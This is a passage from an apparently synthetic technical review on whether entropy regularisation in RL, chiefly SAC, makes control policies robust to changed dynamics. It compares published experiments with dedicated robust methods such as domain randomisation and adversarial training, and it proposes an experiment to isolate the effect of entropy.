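Eysenbach and Levine also compared MaxEnt RL with standard RL on changes other than changes in mass. In Pusher, they placed three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, in a diagonal line across the puck's direct route to the goal. The MaxEnt policy had learned many routes and often got around the blocks, while the standard policy always took the same route and almost always hit them.

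The paper's main text identifies the standard learner as TD3, but the appendix describes it as the same SAC code with an entropy coefficient of 0.00001 instead of 0.01. The appendix version is the better experiment because it changes only the coefficient.

In a second task, a robot had to press a button, and MaxEnt RL was again more robust. The main text says that the box with the button was moved closer to the robot or further away. But according to the appendix, the experimenters shifted the button's position in the policy's observations, so the task tests robustness to false readings rather than to changed dynamics.

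In the most informative of these tests, the experimenters moved the puck a set distance in a random direction 20 steps into the episode. They ran policies trained with several entropy coefficients, 100 times each at every distance. Only the policy with the largest coefficient coped with the larger shifts. All the policies did well when the puck stayed where it was, so a failure to learn the original task can't easily explain the difference.

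Exploration may still be the cause in another way, by teaching the policy to recover from unusual positions. The policy observes where the puck is, so it can correct for a displaced puck if it has learned how to act from that position. A more random policy pushes the puck into more positions during training and so learns to recover from more of them. This would also help against a shove, but it's less clear that it would help with a heavier puck, which responds differently to every push.

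Adding noise to a finished policy doesn't have the same effect as training with entropy regularisation. Eysenbach and Levine showed this in a task where a point moves across a plane, first through a gap between penalised regions and then across open space. The MaxEnt policy was precise near the penalised regions and more random in the open space, so it often found a way around a new L-shaped obstacle. The standard policy always hit the obstacle. With Gaussian noise added to its actions, it could get past, but it also strayed into the penalised regions.

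Only one of the dynamics tests searched for the worst case. In that test, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and for each policy the search algorithm CMA-ES looked for the most harmful hole position within a set distance.

| Largest shift of the hole | Standard RL | MaxEnt RL |
|---|---|---|
| Small | succeeds nearly always | succeeds nearly always |
| 1.5 or 2 cm | fails | still solves the task |
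| Larger | fails | fails |

The task favours a random policy. An episode lasts up to 200 steps and ends as soon as the peg is in the hole, so a policy that keeps varying its movements gets many attempts, whereas a deterministic policy may press on the same wrong spot until time runs out. Randomness helped in the same way in the hidden-cookie example. A walking robot usually cannot try again after a fall, because the fall ends the episode.

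These tests show that MaxEnt RL can be more robust than standard RL, but none of them includes a dedicated robust method. Only the tests with changed masses compare MaxEnt RL with such methods.

### Standard and robust methods on a cart and pole

A year later, an independent comparison found that standard algorithms did about as well as adversarial ones, but it gave little evidence that entropy was the reason. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, trained PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP (the method with a population of adversaries) to balance a pole on a cart. They then disturbed the trained policies with five patterns of force, running 25 episodes at each strength. They applied the force to the top of the pole in one set of tests and added it to the policy's action, which pushes the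 cart, in the other.

| Pattern of the force | Applied to the pole | Added to the action |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | all four similar | RAP best |
| Sudden and lasting | RARL best by a small margin | PPO best |
| Sudden and brief | PPO best | RAP worst |
| Sawtooth wave | little difference, RARL ahead when weak | PPO best, SAC weak |
| Triangle wave | similar to sawtooth, SAC slightly worse | similar to sawtooth |

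Neither the robust methods nor SAC had a consistent advantage. PPO was the strongest standard algorithm, although its objective, unlike SAC's, doesn't reward future entropy. Under a lasting force on the cart, PPO kept an almost perfect score up to 5 newtons. SAC scored slightly higher than PPO under weak forces but failed quickly as the force grew. If entropy were the main source of robustness here, SAC should have beaten PPO more often.

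The scoring rule may have inflated SAC's scores. Each step earns between 0 and 1, and an episode's score is its return divided by its length. Suppose one policy earns 0.8 per step and drops the pole after 20 steps, while another earns 0.7 per step and keeps the pole up for all 250. The first policy scores higher, although only the second has done the task. A companion article, *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022), attributes some of SAC's high scores under strong forces to this effect.

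The finding that robust methods bring little benefit also doesn't hold for domain randomisation. In a supplement, Glossop and colleagues trained PPO with randomised pole length, pole mass and cart mass. The table shows the error in holding the system at its target, so lower numbers are better.

| Test | Plain PPO | Narrow ranges | Medium ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal parameters | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
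| Parameters 1.5 times nominal | 17.27 | 11.38 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Parameters 8 times nominal | 6.88 | 6.13 | 5.06 | 3.64 |
| Force on the pole | 20.58 | 9.99 | 2.35 | 1.51 |

Randomisation is a dedicated robust method, and with medium ranges its error at 1.5 times the nominal parameters was about 98% lower than its base algorithm's. It did no worse in the nominal environment, and it also helped against a force that the policy hadn't trained with. The advantage largely disappeared on a harder task, in which a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle. The randomised policy never learned to follow the circle as accurately as plain PPO did.

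The supplement also reports results for WCPG (worst cases policy gradient), which adds a CVaR objective to SAC. On the cart and pole, it handled changed parameters better than PPO, RARL and RAP, though not as well as PPO with domain randomisation. On the quadrotor, it performed worse than the other methods. These results don't separate the effect of CVaR from that of SAC.

Eysenbach and Levine suggest that entropy might help because a random policy adds noise to its own actions during training, which prepares it for disturbances. But when Glossop and colleagues added white noise to the actions of PPO and RAP during training, they saw no clear improvement in tests with noise, and performance dropped sharply at some high noise levels. SAC's noise differs because the policy can reduce it where precision matters, as in the navigation task. If entropy does make policies robust, that control over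 the noise may be essential.

### Robust methods built on SAC

The 2021 mass test compared SAC with robust methods built on DDPG. In *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021) built the robust methods on SAC instead. They compared plain SAC with SAC plus a PR-MDP adversary, SAC plus domain randomisation, and SC-SAC (state-conservative SAC), which adds a penalty of their own.

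The penalty comes from asking how much value the policy would lose if the state were slightly different. Each number in the state may shift by at most $\epsilon$, and the adversary picks the most harmful direction for each one. If the value function $V$ is nearly linear over such a small distance, the worst value is

$$\min_{\|s'-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon}V(s')\approx V(s)-\epsilon\,\|\nabla_s V(s)\|_1 .$$

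The last term adds up the absolute values of the slopes. If the state has two numbers and the value has slopes of 3 and −4 with respect to them, then $\epsilon=0.005$ gives a penalty of $0.005\times7=0.035$. SC-SAC applies this penalty when it trains both the critic and the actor. It keeps SAC's entropy bonus and doesn't need an adversary network or a simulator with adjustable physics.

SC-SAC suits the deterministic MuJoCo tasks better than a method that uses a KL set, because it also accounts for nearby states that the nominal robot would never reach. When the dynamics are deterministic, its objective matches a robust objective over a set based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into another.

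Kuang and colleagues trained five seeds per method, for a million steps on most tasks, and then varied mass and friction. Each point in their sweeps averages 160 episodes. SC-SAC did better than SAC under the changed parameters and had higher average returns than the PR-MDP version on most tasks. In the nominal environment, SC-SAC learned almost exactly as well as SAC, so its advantage probably comes from robustness rather than better ordinary learning.

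This is the clearest evidence that a dedicated robust method can improve on SAC's entropy bonus. However, the comparison favours SC-SAC in one respect, because Kuang and colleagues searched for the best $\epsilon$ on Hopper but left SAC's entropy coefficient to automatic tuning. A larger fixed coefficient, as in the 2021 mass test, might have narrowed the gap.

The PR-MDP lowered SAC's nominal performance on several tasks, although it had raised DDPG's on most of the tasks that Tessler and colleagues tried. Exploration could explain the difference, since much of the PR-MDP's benefit to DDPG seemed to come from visiting more states. SAC already explores through its random policy, so the adversary may add little useful exploration while still interfering with its actions. SAC may therefore already have some of the advantage that action-robust methods have over DDPG.

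SAC with domain randomisation coped only with changes to the parameter that had been varied in training. When Kuang and colleagues randomised mass during training and then changed friction, or the reverse, the policies did poorly. SC-SAC handled both changes without training on either. This favours SC-SAC when the designer doesn't know what will change, but it isn't a fair test of domain randomisation, since a designer who can vary both parameters would normally do so.

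*DR-SAC*, the offline method that trains against the worst dynamics in a KL set, also improves on SAC. In one test, its average reward was more than 40% higher than SAC's when the mass changed by 120%. In Cartpole, every method first had to reach an average of 500 in the nominal environment. DR-SAC then did more than 75% better than SAC under noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3. Different nominal scores therefore can't explain the gap, but the policies may still have differed in how close they came to dropping the pole in the nominal environment, because 500 is the maximum score in the standard version of the task.

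Some comparisons with SAC measure adaptation instead. *Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) adds a relative-entropy penalty to SAC and tests both versions on HalfCheetah. After 300,000 training steps, the floor's friction suddenly rises to 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times its original value, and learning continues. At 2.5 times, SAC became unstable and never regained its earlier performance, while the modified version lost less and recovered faster. This result is relevant to robots that can keep training after deployment, but it is much weaker evidence of how a fixed policy copes with changed friction.

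### Changing only the entropy bonus

Two studies from 2025 kept the algorithm the same and varied the entropy bonus, but neither compared entropy regularisation with a dedicated robust method. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) trained ten PPO models at each of five entropy levels, including zero. The tasks were to control two chaotic systems, Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. The test added noise to the policy's observations and did not measure robustness to changed dynamics, so the study is relevant here for its design.

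The entropy bonus shrank steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, after which all the models pursued the same objective. Any lasting difference must therefore come from how the early bonus shaped the policy. In the Lorenz system, more entropy generally meant a smaller loss under noise. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, moderate levels helped, but the highest level made the policies less robust again.

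The score was the increase in cost under noise divided by the cost without noise, which can make a mediocre policy look robust. For example, a policy whose cost rises from 20 to 26 has a smaller relative increase (30%) than one whose cost rises from 10 to 15 (50%), but its cost is higher both with and without noise.

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the networks' weights, and found that policies that coped better with noise tended to have smaller ones. Smaller weights limit how sharply the actions can change when the inputs change. A smoother policy has an advantage when its readings are slightly wrong. It may also behave more sensibly in states close to the ones it knows, which would help after a push. It is unclear whether smoothness helps with a heavier torso, because the right action may then differ even in familiar states.

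Ashlag and colleagues did change the environment. They compared learners with no entropy bonus, with policy entropy, and with state entropy, which rewards visiting a wide range of states. They used A2C in the MiniGrid grid world and PPO in Pusher, ran 25 seeds, and tested each policy for 200 episodes. For each kind of bonus, they chose the largest coefficient that reduced nominal performance by less than 5%. A designer can apply this rule without knowing how the environment will change.

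The MiniGrid agents were trained to go from the top left corner of an empty grid to the bottom right. The experimenters then changed the grid in three ways.

| Change at test time | No bonus | Policy entropy | State entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small obstacles scattered over the grid | poor | slightly ahead of state entropy | close behind |
| A large wall | well behind | well behind | clearly best |
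| Goal in a random place | worst | better | best |

These results fit the intuition that policy entropy varies the agent's actions around one main route, while state entropy encourages it to use several routes. A random sideways step can get the agent around a single obstacle but not around a long wall. The state-entropy agents also had some policy entropy, so their results reflect both bonuses.

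In Pusher, state entropy was again clearly better when a wall stood between the puck and the goal. This seems to conflict with Eysenbach and Levine, whose MaxEnt policy often got around an obstacle in the same task. But the two studies used different obstacles, base algorithms and ways of choosing the coefficient. If Ashlag and colleagues used PPO's usual entropy bonus, their result may also reflect that bonus more than MaxEnt RL. Either way, success against one obstacle doesn't show that policy entropy reliably produces alternative routes.

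When the learner estimated state entropy from too few trial runs, it could do worse against the wall than with policy entropy. Nominal performance hardly changed, so a designer would notice the problem only by testing the policy in a changed environment. With enough runs, raising the coefficient improved success against the wall until the gains levelled off.

### An experiment that would isolate entropy

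Studies that vary only the entropy bonus leave out the robust methods, while Kuang and colleagues compare robust methods on SAC but leave the coefficient to automatic tuning. One experiment could do both:

1. Use one SAC implementation throughout, with the same networks, critics and number of training steps.
2. Train it with several fixed entropy coefficients, from almost zero to large.
3. At each coefficient, train a plain version, one with a PR-MDP adversary, one with domain randomisation and one with an adversary that sets the physical parameters.
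4. Freeze every policy and test it on a grid of masses and friction values, recording the average and the lowest return.

Most of the parts needed for this comparison exist. Kuang and colleagues added a PR-MDP adversary to SAC. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) adds an NR-MDP adversary to SAC and tests it against plain SAC under changed mass and friction.

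If plain SAC with a large entropy coefficient matches the robust versions with almost no entropy, entropy can replace a dedicated method. If the robust versions still do better than plain SAC when both have the large coefficient, the dedicated method adds a benefit that entropy doesn't provide. Both could be true, in which case combining entropy with a dedicated method would work best.

A learner with almost no entropy would also collect less varied data, so the comparison needs to control for exploration. One solution is to fill half of every learner's stored experience with data from the same exploratory policy. Another is to follow the PPO study and remove the entropy bonus partway through training. If the robustness then disappears, it depended on continuing to reward randomness, but if it remains, the bonus may have produced it through early exploration.

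The experimenters should also test each policy twice, once with randomly sampled actions and once always taking its most likely action. If a policy gets around a wall only with sampled actions, it is succeeding through repeated random attempts. In the viability experiments with SAC, the benefit remained without random actions.

The coefficient must be chosen before the test, or the MaxEnt learner gets an extra chance to fit the perturbations. The 5% rule that Ashlag and colleagues used would work here, and it could also set the robust methods' budgets.

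Five seeds per version would probably be too few. In the viability experiments, Hopper's survival rate under the strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.42 across training runs. If two versions were trained on five seeds each, their survival rates would have to differ by about 0.53 for the gap to reach two standard errors. With 25 seeds each, a difference of about 0.24 would be enough.
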